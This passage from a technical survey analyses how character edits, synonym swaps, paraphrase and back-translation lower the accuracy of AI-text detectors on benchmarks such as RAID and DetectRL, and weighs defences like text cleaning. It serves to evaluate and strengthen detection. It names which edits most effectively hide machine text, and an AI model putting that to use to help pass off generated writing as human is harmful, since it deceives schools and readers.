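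The signature also appears in human writing that DIPPER has rewritten. Binoculars flagged 14% of these texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, and in the two-sided comparison every detector had a lower AUROC than on unaltered text. Shill and Nandi count these flags as false accusations, which is debatable because a model chose most of the words. The flags would be false accusations at a school that forbids AI-written essays but allows rewording tools, but not at one that forbids both.

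Shill and Nandi head their discussion "Paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors", which overstates the detectors' resistance on *RAID* and understates it on DetectRL. On *RAID*, mean log-likelihood and log-rank lost about 70% of their detections, and Lastde lost more than half. On DetectRL, DIPPER made five of the nine detectors catch more machine texts, including Binoculars, whose detection rate rose from 73% to 78%. Paraphrasing can raise the same detector's detection rate on one collection and lower it on another.

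Results can also change with the rewriter. DetectRL's back-translation attack, which translates text into another language and back, cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9% and that of mean log-likelihood from 42% to 1%. RADAR's detection rate rose from 41% to 43%, but it also flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts. Rewriters built specifically for evasion remain stronger than DIPPER.

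### Reading a failure

The attacks disturb different features of a text, so testing a detector against several of them reveals more than testing it against one. On *RAID*, extra spaces lowered Binoculars' score by 12 points and synonyms lowered it by 44, so Binoculars depends more on which words appear than on regular spacing. Extra spaces hurt RoBERTa more than synonyms did. Tests with random edits alone would have made RoBERTa look much more fragile than Binoculars, even though synonyms hurt Binoculars more than they hurt RoBERTa.

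A detector's score on one class of attack does not reliably predict its score on others. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, trained a detector on about 6 million *RAID* texts, including altered ones, and tested it against the same eleven attacks on texts from held-out prompts. It scored above 90% on zero-width characters and homoglyphs, the attacks that most reduced the scores of the other detectors, but its own score fell most under paraphrasing.

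The table below lists the most likely explanation when a detector fails against each class of attack. An attack can expose more than one weakness, because a synonym may split into more tokens than the original word, and a paraphrase changes both the words and the sentence structure. The last row applies to every class and requires the tester to alter human texts too.

| Class of attack | Weakness that a failure points to | What a pass does not prove |
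|---|---|---|
| Random deletions and typos | Tokenizer: the detector needs intact, familiar tokens | That it can cope with correctly spelt substitutes |
| Spacing, case and layout | Tokenizer, or formatting habits that a classifier learned in training | That it can cope with any change to the words |
| Zero-width characters and homoglyphs | Tokenizer | That it can cope with characters the tester didn't include |
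| Listed misspellings and regional spellings | Tokenizer, under errors and variants that people really write | Anything much, if the list matched few words in the texts |
| Synonyms from a list | Word choice, or a reaction to words that don't fit the sentence | That it can cope with substitutes that do fit |
| Synonyms from a model | Word choice | That it can cope with a recast sentence |
| Paraphrase and back-translation | Sentence form, together with word choice | That it can cope with a different rewriter, or one built for evasion |
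| Any attack that leaves two-sided AUROC steady but changes the share of texts flagged | Threshold: the detector can still rank texts, but the old cut-off no longer suits them | A steady AUROC does not prove that the cut-off still works |

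## How can the strength of different attacks be compared?

In Shill and Nandi's tests on *RAID*, Binoculars lost far more detections to synonyms than to listed misspellings, but the synonyms also changed about twenty times as many words. To compare attacks fairly, a tester has to know how much of the text each one changed. The mutation rate that papers usually report is a poor guide to this.

### Rate, coverage and share of the text

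The mutation rate is the share of the places open to an attack that the program changes. Coverage is the share of the text that those places make up. Multiplying the two gives the share of the text that changes:

share of words changed = coverage × mutation rate

If articles make up 8% of a text's words and the program deletes half of them, the text loses 4% of its words. An attack with a rate of 100% can change very little of a text if there are few places where it applies.

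Dugan and colleagues set a separate rate for each attack in *RAID*, and each rate has its own denominator. In the last column of the table, the figures for homoglyphs and articles are rough estimates, and the others are Shill and Nandi's measurements.

| Attack in *RAID* | Mutation rate | Places open to it | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 100% | Letters with a listed lookalike | Most (estimate) |
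| British spellings | 100% | Words in an American–British dictionary | 0.7% |
| Synonyms from BERT | 50% | Tokens | 20.9% |
| Deleted articles | 50% | "a", "an" and "the" | About 4% (estimate) |
| Random digits | 50% | Digits | 1.1% |
| Listed misspellings | 20% | Words in a list of common misspellings | 1.0% |
| Changed case | 5% | Tokens | 4.7% |

Changing case has the lowest rate in the table but alters nearly seven times as many words as British spelling does at 100%. The misspelling attack changed a fifth of the words on its list, which amounted to 1% of the text, so about one word in twenty was on the list. The formula doesn't apply to the synonym attack, because its 50% rate only sets a maximum number of swaps.

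Dugan and colleagues read altered texts and chose rates that kept the edits inconspicuous. They replaced every letter they could with a lookalike because they had kept only lookalikes that an untrained eye can't detect. They used DIPPER to paraphrase whole texts because a correct paraphrase doesn't stand out. A misplaced capital letter is easy to notice, which presumably explains the 5% rate.

*RAID* therefore compares attacks that its makers judged about equally suspicious, even though the attacks change the text by very different amounts. This comparison is useful for estimating how much damage an attacker could do before a reader notices, but not for finding out whether a detector is more sensitive to spelling or to word choice.

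### Three attacks on the same 400 words

A 400-word text with about five letters per word has about 2,400 characters, including spaces. If 8% of the words are articles, which is plausible for ordinary English prose, the text has 32 articles. A recipe or a poem may have far fewer.

| Attack | Stated rate | Places open | Words changed | Share of words | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting random characters | 5% | 2,400 characters | About 90 | 23% | 120 |
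| Deleting articles | 50% | 32 articles | 16 | 4% | About 55 |
| Synonyms, as measured on *RAID* | 50% | 400 words | 84 | 21% | About 400 |

Deleting 5% of characters changes more than five times as many words as deleting 50% of articles, and about as many as the synonym attack at 21%. The character and synonym attacks at these rates would therefore be a reasonable pair for comparing the effects of broken tokens and changed word choice.

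The share of words changed depends on what counts as a change. Character deletion also removes about 20 of the spaces, which joins some undamaged words to their neighbours. Counting those words as changed raises deletion's share from 23% to about 30%. The edit distances in the last column assume that a typical synonym differs from the original word by about five characters. Measured by edit distance, the synonym attack changes the text more than three times as much as character deletion.

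Adjusting for dose, the share of words changed, can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On *RAID*, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo lost 47 points of detection to synonyms and 12 to article deletion. Per 1% of words changed, it lost about 2.2 points to synonyms and 3 to article deletion, which makes article deletion the stronger attack. For Binoculars, the figures are 2.1 and 1.8, so synonyms remain stronger. These are crude averages that depend on the assumed number of articles, but they suggest that much of the synonym attack's apparent strength comes from changing more words.

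The amount of text changed can differ between attacks by even more than this. Devalla and colleagues deleted half of all characters in their Hindi, Telugu and Tamil texts, which leaves hardly a word intact. An attack that uses a word list is unlikely to change nearly as much.

### Other ways to measure the dose

In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang and colleagues call the amount an attack changes a text its "budget", and they define a strong attack as one that causes a large drop in detection on a small budget. They measure the budget of character edits by edit distance, which makes typos and homoglyphs easy to compare. The measure works poorly for word substitutions, since one ordinary synonym can add as much edit distance as five typos.

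The comparison also depends on how edits are counted. Wang and colleagues count a zero-width character as two bytes, so on their charts it is twice as large an edit as a typo. Neither the way people read nor the way tokenizers split text gives any particular reason to count it as two edits. If edits were counted in characters instead, the attack would appear to achieve the same effect with half as much editing.

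Character overlap has a different fault, which is that it counts changes readers can't see. Shill and Nandi found a trigram similarity to the original of 0.99 for texts with deleted articles, 0.69 for synonyms, 0.50 for DIPPER's paraphrases and 0.12 for homoglyphs. By this measure, swapping in lookalike letters changes a text far more than having a model rewrite every sentence.

Sentence similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two texts. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is close to 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Shill and Nandi report a similarity of 0.92 for synonyms and 0.87 for paraphrase, and they conclude that synonyms preserve meaning better. They may be right, but these scores are weak evidence. The synonym attack leaves about four-fifths of the words unchanged, which probably raises the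 similarity even if the replacements change the meaning.

Even when one of the milder attacks introduces factual errors, the measure can change very little. Texts with random digits score 0.997 on average, slightly higher than the 0.994 for texts with British spellings, although random digits can make every date in an essay wrong and British spellings change no facts. The random-digit score is high partly because about half of the texts had no digits changed, and their perfect scores raise the average.

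Wang and colleagues used a related measure, BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by similarity of meaning. At equal BERTScore, replacing words hurt detectors more than paraphrasing sentences did. They suggest that a swapped word causes a sharp local drop in probability, while a paraphrase spreads its effect over a longer stretch. Two other automatic measures gave equivalent results, but the finding could still change if human readers judged how much each attack altered the text. For example, a dictionary that turns "interest rate" into "curiosity rate" may barely lower an automatic score even though it badly damages the sentence.

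Attacks that change how the generator writes leave no original text to compare with, so Wang and colleagues use perplexity and MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a collection of machine texts resembles human writing. When they had GPT-4 write with certain letters exchanged and then restored the letters, their version of GLTR kept only 16% of its original AUROC, but MAUVE also fell from 0.48 to 0.06. Giving GPT-4 example texts instead raised MAUVE to 0.68, and GLTR kept 97% of its AUROC. A budget in MAUVE can't be converted into edit distance, so Wang and colleagues' four families of attacks have no common scale.

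Human readers can judge directly whether a text looks suspicious. But Dugan and colleagues reviewed their own attacks, knew what to look for and gave no numerical ratings, so another laboratory can't match their standard exactly. Ratings from outside readers, like those Le and colleagues collected for misspellings, would be easier to reproduce. They cost more, though, and apply only to a particular audience, since a British teacher, for example, will find nothing odd about "colour". Readers also won't notice invisible characters, which a simple program could find at once.

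### Damage at different doses

A tester can repeat an attack at several rates to see how quickly the damage grows and whether it stops growing, which a test at one rate can't show. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* includes results at several rates for homoglyph attacks on a single RoBERTa detector, which caught all of the machine texts before the attack.

| Replacement rate | Mean replacements per text | Texts missed | Mean detector score |
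|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

The first 15 replacements make the detector miss 13% of the texts, and the next 15 raise that to 32%. After about 45 replacements, doubling the number adds only one percentage point. A tester who tried only replacement rates of 20% and 30% would conclude that the rate hardly matters, while one who tried only 5% and 10% would conclude that doubling the rate more than doubles the share of missed texts.

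The last column may help explain why the curve levels off. At every rate above zero, the mean score almost equals the share of texts that the detector still catches. For example, the mean is 0.868 when 87% are caught and 0.590 when 59% are caught. That would happen if nearly every text scored close to 1 or close to 0. The attack seems to lower some texts' scores to near 0 and barely change the rest, even with extra replacements. The paper doesn't explain what distinguishes the two groups.

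The curve depends on this detector as much as on the attack. When Wolff and Wolff replaced 1.5% of characters, an older RoBERTa classifier missed more than half of the machine texts, probably in part because they had chosen letters for their effect. *RAID* replaces every letter it can, so its homoglyph results don't show the effect of replacing only a few.

Some detectors get worse as the dose of an attack rises, then improve again at higher doses. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's classifiers when a program replaced more and more words, and in their DeBERTa classifier under paraphrasing. They suspect that the rewriting model's signature replaces the generator's. A benchmark that tested only one dose would exaggerate the weakness if it used the dose where the detector did worst, and miss it if it used the highest.

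The curves of two attacks can also cross, with one stronger at light doses and the other at heavy ones. In that case, calling either attack stronger only makes sense at a stated dose.

### How scoring changes the ranking

Even with the doses fixed, the strongest attack depends on the score. The table gives Shill and Nandi's results for Binoculars on *RAID*.

| Attack | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
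|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Synonyms | **0.67** | 0.80 | 30% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.80 | 0.68 | **16%** |
| Zero-width characters | 0.99 | **0.65** | 80% |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Extra spaces | 0.82 | 0.84 | 62% |

The strongest attack, in bold, is different in each column. Homoglyphs leave most machine texts scoring above most unaltered human texts, so the one-sided AUROC falls only a little. But the 1% threshold lies near the top of the human scores, and few of the altered machine texts reach it. For mean log-likelihood, paraphrase ranks fourth by one-sided AUROC and first by detection rate. An institution that uses a fixed threshold should look at the detection rate and the share of altered human texts that the detector flags.

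A fixed threshold can mislead too, if the tester doesn't report how many texts the detector missed before the attack. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the success rate of the homoglyph attack is 30% at the default threshold and 97% at a very strict one. The attack sounds three times as effective against the strict setting. But at that setting the detector caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine texts, so it missed almost everything anyway. At the default threshold it caught 98.5%, and most of the misses under attack were the attack's doing. (It also flagged 76% of formal human texts there, so neither setting was usable.)

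Refitting the threshold also hides damage. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) scored detectors by AUROC and F1. According to Shill and Nandi, it chose a new F1 threshold for each condition, using the one that gave the highest Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) on the evaluation texts themselves.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones. Its J is 0.85, and its F1 is 0.92 if there are equal numbers of each. After an attack on the machine texts, the same threshold catches only 20% of them, and F1 falls to 0.32. A lower threshold might catch 75% while flagging 15% of human texts. A tester who refits the threshold this way would report an F1 of 0.79 and call the attack mild, even though a school still using the old threshold would miss 80% of machine texts.

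Refitting also produces odd results when an attack reverses the ranking. Any threshold between the extremes then flags more human texts than machine texts, so the best J is about 0, which the detector can reach by flagging either nothing or everything. Flagging nothing gives an F1 of 0, while flagging everything gives 0.67 if half the texts are human. This may explain some results in *DetectRL*, where a detector based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are, had similar AUROCs on text by PaLM-2 (0.45) and Llama-2 (0.43) but very different F1 scores (0.17 and 0.67).

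*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual successor to the benchmark, set thresholds on training texts and kept them for testing. It reports macro-F1 both at the threshold with the highest J and at 1% false positives. This is a clear improvement, but a detector that flags nothing still scores 0.33 if half of the texts are human. At 1% false positives, mean log-likelihood scored 0.38 on ordinary test texts, 0.36 under paraphrase and 0.33 under character edits. Its score on ordinary texts was already so close to 0.33 that these numbers can't show which attack is stronger.

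### What averages hide

*DetectRL-X* divides its attacks into two groups, with four kinds of paraphrase in one and four kinds of perturbation in the other. The perturbations are inserting, substituting or deleting characters, and inserting zero-width characters. Its leaderboard gives one average for each group, which doesn't show how much of the damage came from deletion.

Whether paraphrase or perturbation is the stronger attack depends on the detector. At the threshold with the highest J, Binoculars' macro-F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.53 under paraphrase and to 0.46 under perturbation. A multilingual DeBERTa classifier was hurt more by paraphrase, falling from 1.00 to 0.73, compared with 0.98 under perturbation. An average over all detectors would mostly reflect how many detectors of each type the benchmark included.

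Averages within a type of detector can be just as misleading. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of *DetectRL-X*, perturbation lowered the trained classifiers' scores by 13 points on average, but two of the three lost about 2 points each and the third, Biscope, lost 35. Averaging over attacks can also hide large differences. Across languages and detectors, the most and least damaging of the eight attacks were both paraphrases. Rewriting by one type of model left an average score of 0.39, and back-translation left 0.58.

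In an average across attacks, gains on some can also cancel losses on others. On Wang and colleagues' leaderboard, the large OpenAI classifier keeps an average of 92% of its AUROC across all attacks, ahead of DeBERTa at 87%. Two families of attacks made the OpenAI classifier perform better, and its scores above 100% on them raise its average. Under character edits it keeps only 58%, while DeBERTa's figure is 104%.

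Percentages of the original AUROC are hard to compare because chance, an AUROC of 0.5, is a different percentage of each detector's original score. The weakest version of DetectGPT started at 0.69 and keeps 75% of that under paraphrasing, which leaves it at 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A detector that started at 0.92 and kept the same percentage would score 0.69.

A group label can also hide differences in what the attacks have access to. The perturbations in the original *DetectRL* came from DeepWordBug, TextFooler and TextBugger, which normally use a classifier to find the most damaging words. These perturbations lowered the average AUROC of detectors that need no training by 38 points, while paraphrases lowered it by 16. This result is not evidence that randomly placed typos are stronger than paraphrases.

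### Generator choice as a yardstick

An attack's effect on a detector's AUROC is easier to judge when compared with how much that AUROC varies without any attack. Shill and Nandi scored unaltered texts from eleven generators, each used with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Binoculars' AUROC ranged from 1.00 on greedy ChatGPT text to 0.43 on sampled MPT text, a gap of 0.57. The most damaging attack, synonyms, lowered its AUROC by 0.18.

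For eight of the nine detectors, the gap between generators was larger than the loss from the worst attack. RADAR, for example, had a gap of 0.37 and a loss of 0.02. The exception was RoBERTa, which lost 0.71 to zero-width characters and had a gap of 0.62. All nine detectors did best on text generated with greedy decoding and worst on text generated by sampling, so the gap reflects the decoding setting as well as the generating model.

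Dugan and colleagues' results also show that detection can depend more on the generator than on the attack. At 5% false positives, Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 45.2% of MPT's, a gap of 54 points. Homoglyphs, the most effective attack against it in their selection, lowered its detection rate by 42 points. A mild-looking change in generator settings can have an even larger effect. On news articles, Binoculars detected every greedy GPT-4 text but only 0.1% of texts that Mistral generated by sampling with a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared.

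The comparison is somewhat biased against the attacks because it sets the two extremes of 22 combinations, with about 33 texts in each on average, against an attack's average effect over all of them. That average includes generators that Binoculars already couldn't detect, where an attack could do little more damage. On *DetectRL*, whose four generators don't include MPT or Mistral, Shill and Nandi measured a larger loss for Binoculars: back-translation lowered its AUROC by 0.36, from 0.96 to 0.60. In the benchmark's original results, its AUROC ranged from 0.55 on Claude's text to 0.97 on Llama-2's, though some of those texts had been altered. The choice of generator clearly matters a lot, but the claim that it matters more than any attack is better supported for *RAID* than in general.

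### What a comparable report needs

Shill and Nandi recommend that researchers publish detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate with confidence intervals, and the share of altered human texts that each detector flags. They also want results broken down by text length and type of detector, a description of the mix of generators, and a statement of whether anyone cleaned the texts before scoring. They don't ask for the dose, without which readers still can't compare two attacks. A fuller report would add:

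- **The edit and its unit.** "5% deletion" should specify whether the program deletes 5% of characters, visible letters or words, and whether spaces count.
- **Coverage and actual change.** Testers should give the average number of places open to the attack, the share of words changed and the share of texts left untouched.
- **The choice of places.** A random choice, a choice by a language model and a search using a detector's scores are different attacks, even if the edits look alike.
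- **Several doses.** At least one should be light enough to occur in ordinary writing.
- **The starting point.** Each result needs the same detector's score on unaltered text, the texts used to set the threshold and the false-positive rate it actually produced.
- **Separate results.** Each attack and detector should have its own row, with the detector's version and underlying language model, before any averaging.
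- **A check with readers.** People who haven't seen the originals should judge whether the altered texts are understandable and whether they look suspicious.

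## Which of these edits can a detector undo or learn to withstand?

English words don't contain zero-width characters, so a program can delete every one it finds and recover the original text. When an attack deletes a letter, the program has nothing to look for. Most other edits fall between these two in how hard they are to undo. The table sorts the edits by what a defender needs to undo them, based on how each edit works.

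| Edit | Can a program recover the original? | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Yes, almost always | A list of invisible characters |
| Extra spaces | Yes, unless the writer also used double spaces | Nothing |
| Homoglyphs | Mostly | A table of lookalikes |
| Listed misspellings | Mostly | A word list |
| Changed case | Partly, because "Will" may be a name | Rules for capitals and a list of names |
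| Deleted letters and random typos | Sometimes, by guessing | A word list and usually a language model |
| Deleted articles | Often, by guessing | A model of grammar |
| Random digits | No | |
| Synonyms | No | |
| Paraphrase | No | |

A defender can sometimes put every text into the same standard form instead of recovering the original. For instance, converting everything to lower case removes the changed-case attack, even if the defender doesn't know which capitals the writer used. But the detector then loses any useful information in the capitals, and its language model must score text that looks unlike most of its training data.

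### What cleaning restores

Shill and Nandi cleaned the altered *RAID* texts, both human-written and machine-written, and scored them again at the old thresholds. Their basic cleaner deletes zero-width characters, replaces lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC, a standard normalization that converts variants such as full-width letters into plain ones.

The cleaner exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original. After cleaning, all nine detectors returned to their normal detection rates, and the share of human texts flagged by the mean log-likelihood detector fell from 98% to 1%.

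With homoglyphs, the cleaner restored only 31% of texts exactly, mostly because *RAID* uses two lookalikes for the capital I and the table contains only one. This hardly affected detection rates, which recovered to between 86% and 104% of their normal level. On DetectRL, the recovery ranged from 16% to 91%. The homoglyph attack there also replaces words, and the table covered only 62% of its substituted characters.

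When Shill and Nandi added a cleaning step that reduces every run of spaces to a single space, detection under the extra-spaces attack returned to between 90% and 100% of normal. RoBERTa, which had caught nothing under this attack, recovered to 90%. However, cleaning also made RoBERTa flag more unaltered human texts. This classifier is sensitive to layout, and its threshold was set on texts that hadn't been cleaned. A developer who adds cleaning should therefore set the threshold on cleaned human texts. The developer needs to do this only once, not for each attack, because every text is cleaned in the same way.

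Shill and Nandi also tried the full Unicode list of lookalikes, with 1,861 entries, and concluded that a larger table is worse. The full list changed 15% of the unaltered *RAID* texts, compared with 3% for the small table, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts as a result. The detection results give weaker support for their conclusion. Under the homoglyph attack, detection was lower with the full list than with the small table for four detectors, higher for three and the same for two. The version with the full list also seems to have collapsed spaces, since it restored detection under the extra-spaces attack, so RoBERTa's additional false accusations may come from that step.

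The small table also had an advantage on *RAID* because it covers almost all the characters substituted there. It reversed 99.3% of the substitutions, compared with 99.9% for the full list. On DetectRL, the small table reversed 62% and the full list 98%. A defender who doesn't know which lookalikes to expect has to choose between missing some and changing more text that was never attacked.

Even the small table can damage legitimate text. It turns the Greek letter alpha into a Latin "a", which would garble a physics abstract, and it would also garble a Russian quotation. Deleting invisible characters is safe in ordinary English prose, but Persian and Hindi use some of them to control how letters join. A school that receives work in several languages needs text-cleaning software that accounts for the language.

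### A weak detector or a missing step?

Suppose two laboratories test Binoculars on texts containing zero-width characters, using the same formula and language models, but only one cleans the texts first. The laboratory that skips cleaning reports that the detector flags most human writers, and the other finds nothing unusual. Shill and Nandi conclude that published results for these attacks measure whether anyone cleaned the text.

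Commercial detectors may already replace lookalike characters before scoring text. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, homoglyphs made almost no difference to GPTZero but nearly disabled Originality.ai. That would make sense if only GPTZero replaced them, though it could also have learned to handle them in training.

For a school, a missing cleaning step is still a fault in the product it uses, but it is much easier to fix than a detector's overreliance on word choice. A tester can distinguish the two faults by reporting results with and without cleaning. The software could also show the reader what it removed. Thousands of invisible characters in an essay are good evidence that something altered the file, although they don't show who wrote the words.

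### Why a deleted letter is hard to put back

The damaged sentence about flood defences contains "mont". If one letter is missing, the original could be any of 126 strings, counting every letter of the alphabet in every position. A word list narrows these to two common words, "month" and "mount". A program has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them, and "next mont" makes "month" much more likely.

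The program also has to detect the error, and if it only looks for unknown words, it will miss "net" in place of "next". A good corrector could probably repair many of the damaged words at a deletion rate of 0.05, but at the rate of 0.5 that Devalla and colleagues used, too little of each word survives, and nearby words are too damaged to help.

The attacker needs only a random number generator, but the defender needs a word list and usually a language model for the text's language. Both are easy to find for English. For Telugu or Tamil, a poor word list could make the corrector replace correct but uncommon words, adding errors to texts that had none.

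*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes an attack with typos and homoglyphs as easy to remove by preprocessing. Shill and Nandi's results support this for homoglyphs but don't show whether it holds for typos, because their cleaner doesn't correct spelling.

Spelling correction could also make human writing look more like machine writing. In the earlier example, one missing letter in "government" lowered a passage's mean log-likelihood from −1.89 to −2.50. If a person had made that slip, correcting it would raise the mean back to −1.89, and a detector with a threshold of −2.0 would flag the corrected passage but not the misspelled one.

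A corrector based on a language model may go further, because it tends to choose the most predictable word that fits the damaged letters. Machine text consists largely of predictable words, so the corrector will often restore the original word. It is more likely to choose the wrong word when a person used an unusual one, and the error makes the text more predictable than the original. The machine text then returns roughly to its original score, while the human text ends up closer to the machine text's score.

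A fair test of spelling correction would include altered and unaltered texts by people and machines, and the tester would correct all of them before setting the detector's threshold. The human texts should come from careless writers as well as edited publications. Published news has so few typos that correction would barely change it, so a test that used only news would miss the harm to students who type badly.

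### Using the size of the correction as evidence

A detector can measure the damage from an edit instead of discarding it. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called perturbation-invariant feature engineering (PIFE). The program produces a standardised copy of the text, then compares it with the original using edit distance, shared vocabulary, word order and a sentence-similarity score. A classifier called ModernBERT learns from these measurements and the original text.

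Teja and colleagues compared PIFE with ordinary adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the classifier's training data. Both methods used ModernBERT and a collection of news articles, with 1,087 human and 14,131 machine texts from 13 language models. The table shows the percentage of altered machine texts that each method caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Adversarial training | PIFE |
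|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Deleted characters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Homoglyphs | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Paraphrase | 51.2 | 85.4 |

These are large gains, but the classifier may have learned that damaged text comes from machines. According to the description of adversarial training, the training data contained altered machine texts but no altered human ones. If PIFE used the same data, any sizeable correction would be a sign of machine text. That could explain why PIFE did better on machine texts with missing letters than ModernBERT did on unaltered ones before any training on altered texts, when it caught 94.3% of them.

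A detector that works this way would be likely to flag careless typists wrongly. Teja and colleagues write that they applied the attacks to their whole collection, but they don't make clear whether the false-positive rates include altered human texts. Altering human and AI texts equally in training would fix the bias against careless typists. The size of the correction would then be weak evidence of authorship by itself, though it might still help the classifier decide how much weight to give the damaged words.

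The test set also has only about 109 human texts, a tenth of the total, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows about one wrongly flagged text, and the threshold depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. Teja and colleagues don't explain how their program standardises words with missing letters, so the deletion result isn't evidence that spelling correction works.

The gain under paraphrase is harder to explain. PIFE detected 34 percentage points more of the paraphrased texts, but a good paraphrase has no invisible characters or spelling mistakes, so its standardised copy should be nearly identical to it. Removing the measurements one at a time would show where the gain comes from.

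Both methods were trained and tested on the same kinds of attack, so the results don't show how well either would work against a new one. A developer could check this by leaving deletion attacks out of the training data and then testing on them.

### Training on altered texts

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a detector doesn't learn to resist zero-width characters and homoglyphs from ordinary text alone. Their detector treats the token probabilities as a signal, separates its fast and slow fluctuations, and passes the result to an image classifier. They trained one version on all their *RAID* training texts and another on a subset without altered texts. The second version was noticeably weaker against both attacks.

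The table gives each version's AUROC on three kinds of test.

| Test texts | Trained without altered texts | Trained with altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| *RAID* | 0.836 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.784 | 0.739 |
| Medical and legal texts | 0.826 | 0.956 |

The detector trained on altered texts did much better on *RAID* and on unfamiliar subjects, but worse on generators it hadn't seen. Liu and colleagues think the altered texts made human and machine writing harder to tell apart. They may be right, but the smaller training set also excluded texts generated by sampling, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes. They also don't report a separate false-positive rate for altered human texts in their main results.

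Cleaning the text looks like the better defence against zero-width characters and homoglyphs. It needs no retraining, and the classifier doesn't have to learn to treat strange characters as normal. Adversarial training makes more sense for edits that a cleaner can't undo, such as synonym swaps.

In *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a network that reconstructs text from a noisy version to try to make small character and word edits matter less. They also tested attacks that try to make human texts look machine-written, as well as the reverse. In one set of results, an attack that used about a thousand queries per text cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on machine texts from 100% to 1.5%, but on human texts only from 99.5% to 98.5%. Results for log-rank were similar. These attacks searched for damaging edits, so the low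 rate of false accusations may not apply to edits such as zero-width insertion, which can shift a detector's scores for every human text in the same direction.

### Comparing a text with its shuffled version

*Luminol-AIDetect*, by La Cava and Tagarelli, describes a detector that requires no training on attacks. It measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling the text. La Cava and Tagarelli expect shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text. For each kind of writing, they work out in advance how the two perplexities usually compare in human texts and in texts by GPT-3. The detector then labels a new text as human or machine, depending on which pattern it fits better.

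They tested the detector on *RAID*'s eleven attacks. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that this detector and two others missed under eight of those attacks.

| Attack | *Luminol-AIDetect* | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.2 | 40.8 | 96.6 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.6 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Synonyms | 31.6 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Paraphrase | 18.7 | 13.8 | 17.1 |
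| Changed case | 16.0 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Extra spaces | 12.1 | 8.7 | 21.5 |
| Deleted articles | 10.1 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Listed misspellings | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

Across all eleven attacks, *Luminol-AIDetect* missed an average of 9.4% of texts and Binoculars missed 22.0%. But Binoculars missed fewer texts under every attack except zero-width characters, homoglyphs and synonyms. A cleaner can largely undo the first two, and without them both detectors missed an average of 11.4%. The main strength of *Luminol-AIDetect* is therefore against synonyms, where it missed fewer than half as many texts as Binoculars.

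The near-zero false-positive rate is little evidence of robustness, because La Cava and Tagarelli altered only the machine texts. They also chose one group of settings to minimise false positives and another to minimise misses. They appear to report the best figure from each, so a user may not get both results from the same settings.

Layout may explain much of the detector's success. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, but if a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words instead, which does far more damage. In the data, every human text is a single paragraph, while the machine texts average between 2 and 19 paragraphs, depending on the kind of writing. Many machine texts therefore probably get the more damaging shuffle because of their line breaks.

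The perplexity figures fit this explanation. Machine-written news, poetry and recipes have the most paragraphs, and shuffling multiplied their perplexity by about 15, 16 and 5 on average. For the other kinds of writing, it roughly doubled perplexity or raised it less, on average. Among human poems, the median rise was only 9%, but the mean was about threefold. About 8% of the human poems in one part of the data counted as a single sentence, so a few poems with shuffled words could easily have pulled up the mean.

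To check this, a tester could remove the paragraph breaks from the machine texts or add them to the human ones. If the detector depends on layout, removing breaks would make it miss more machine texts, and adding them would make it flag more human texts. A text-cleaning step that removes line breaks along with extra spaces could also accidentally disable such a detector.

### Rewriting every text, or moving the threshold

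Shill and Nandi tested paraphrasing every text before scoring it, another defence that needs no knowledge of the attack. An attacker can tailor an essay to a detector but can't control how the defender's paraphraser will change it. Shill and Nandi made five paraphrases each of 100 human and 100 machine texts and scored the paraphrases with Fast-DetectGPT.

Paraphrasing as a defence made detection worse. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when an attacker had already paraphrased the machine texts. The gap between the average scores of human and machine texts shrank from 4.8 to 1.2. The defence removes some of the attacker's changes, but it also replaces much of the wording that distinguished human from machine texts.

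A detector could instead reset its threshold for each batch of incoming texts. This could help if an edit lowered the scores of both human and machine texts, as synonyms in both did for mean log-likelihood. But if only the machine texts contain synonyms, the human scores don't change, and lowering the threshold to catch the altered texts would flag more human texts.

The number of machine-written texts in a batch is also unknown. Suppose a school flags the five highest-scoring essays out of every hundred. If nobody used AI, it wrongly flags five students. If forty students did, it misses at least thirty-five of them.
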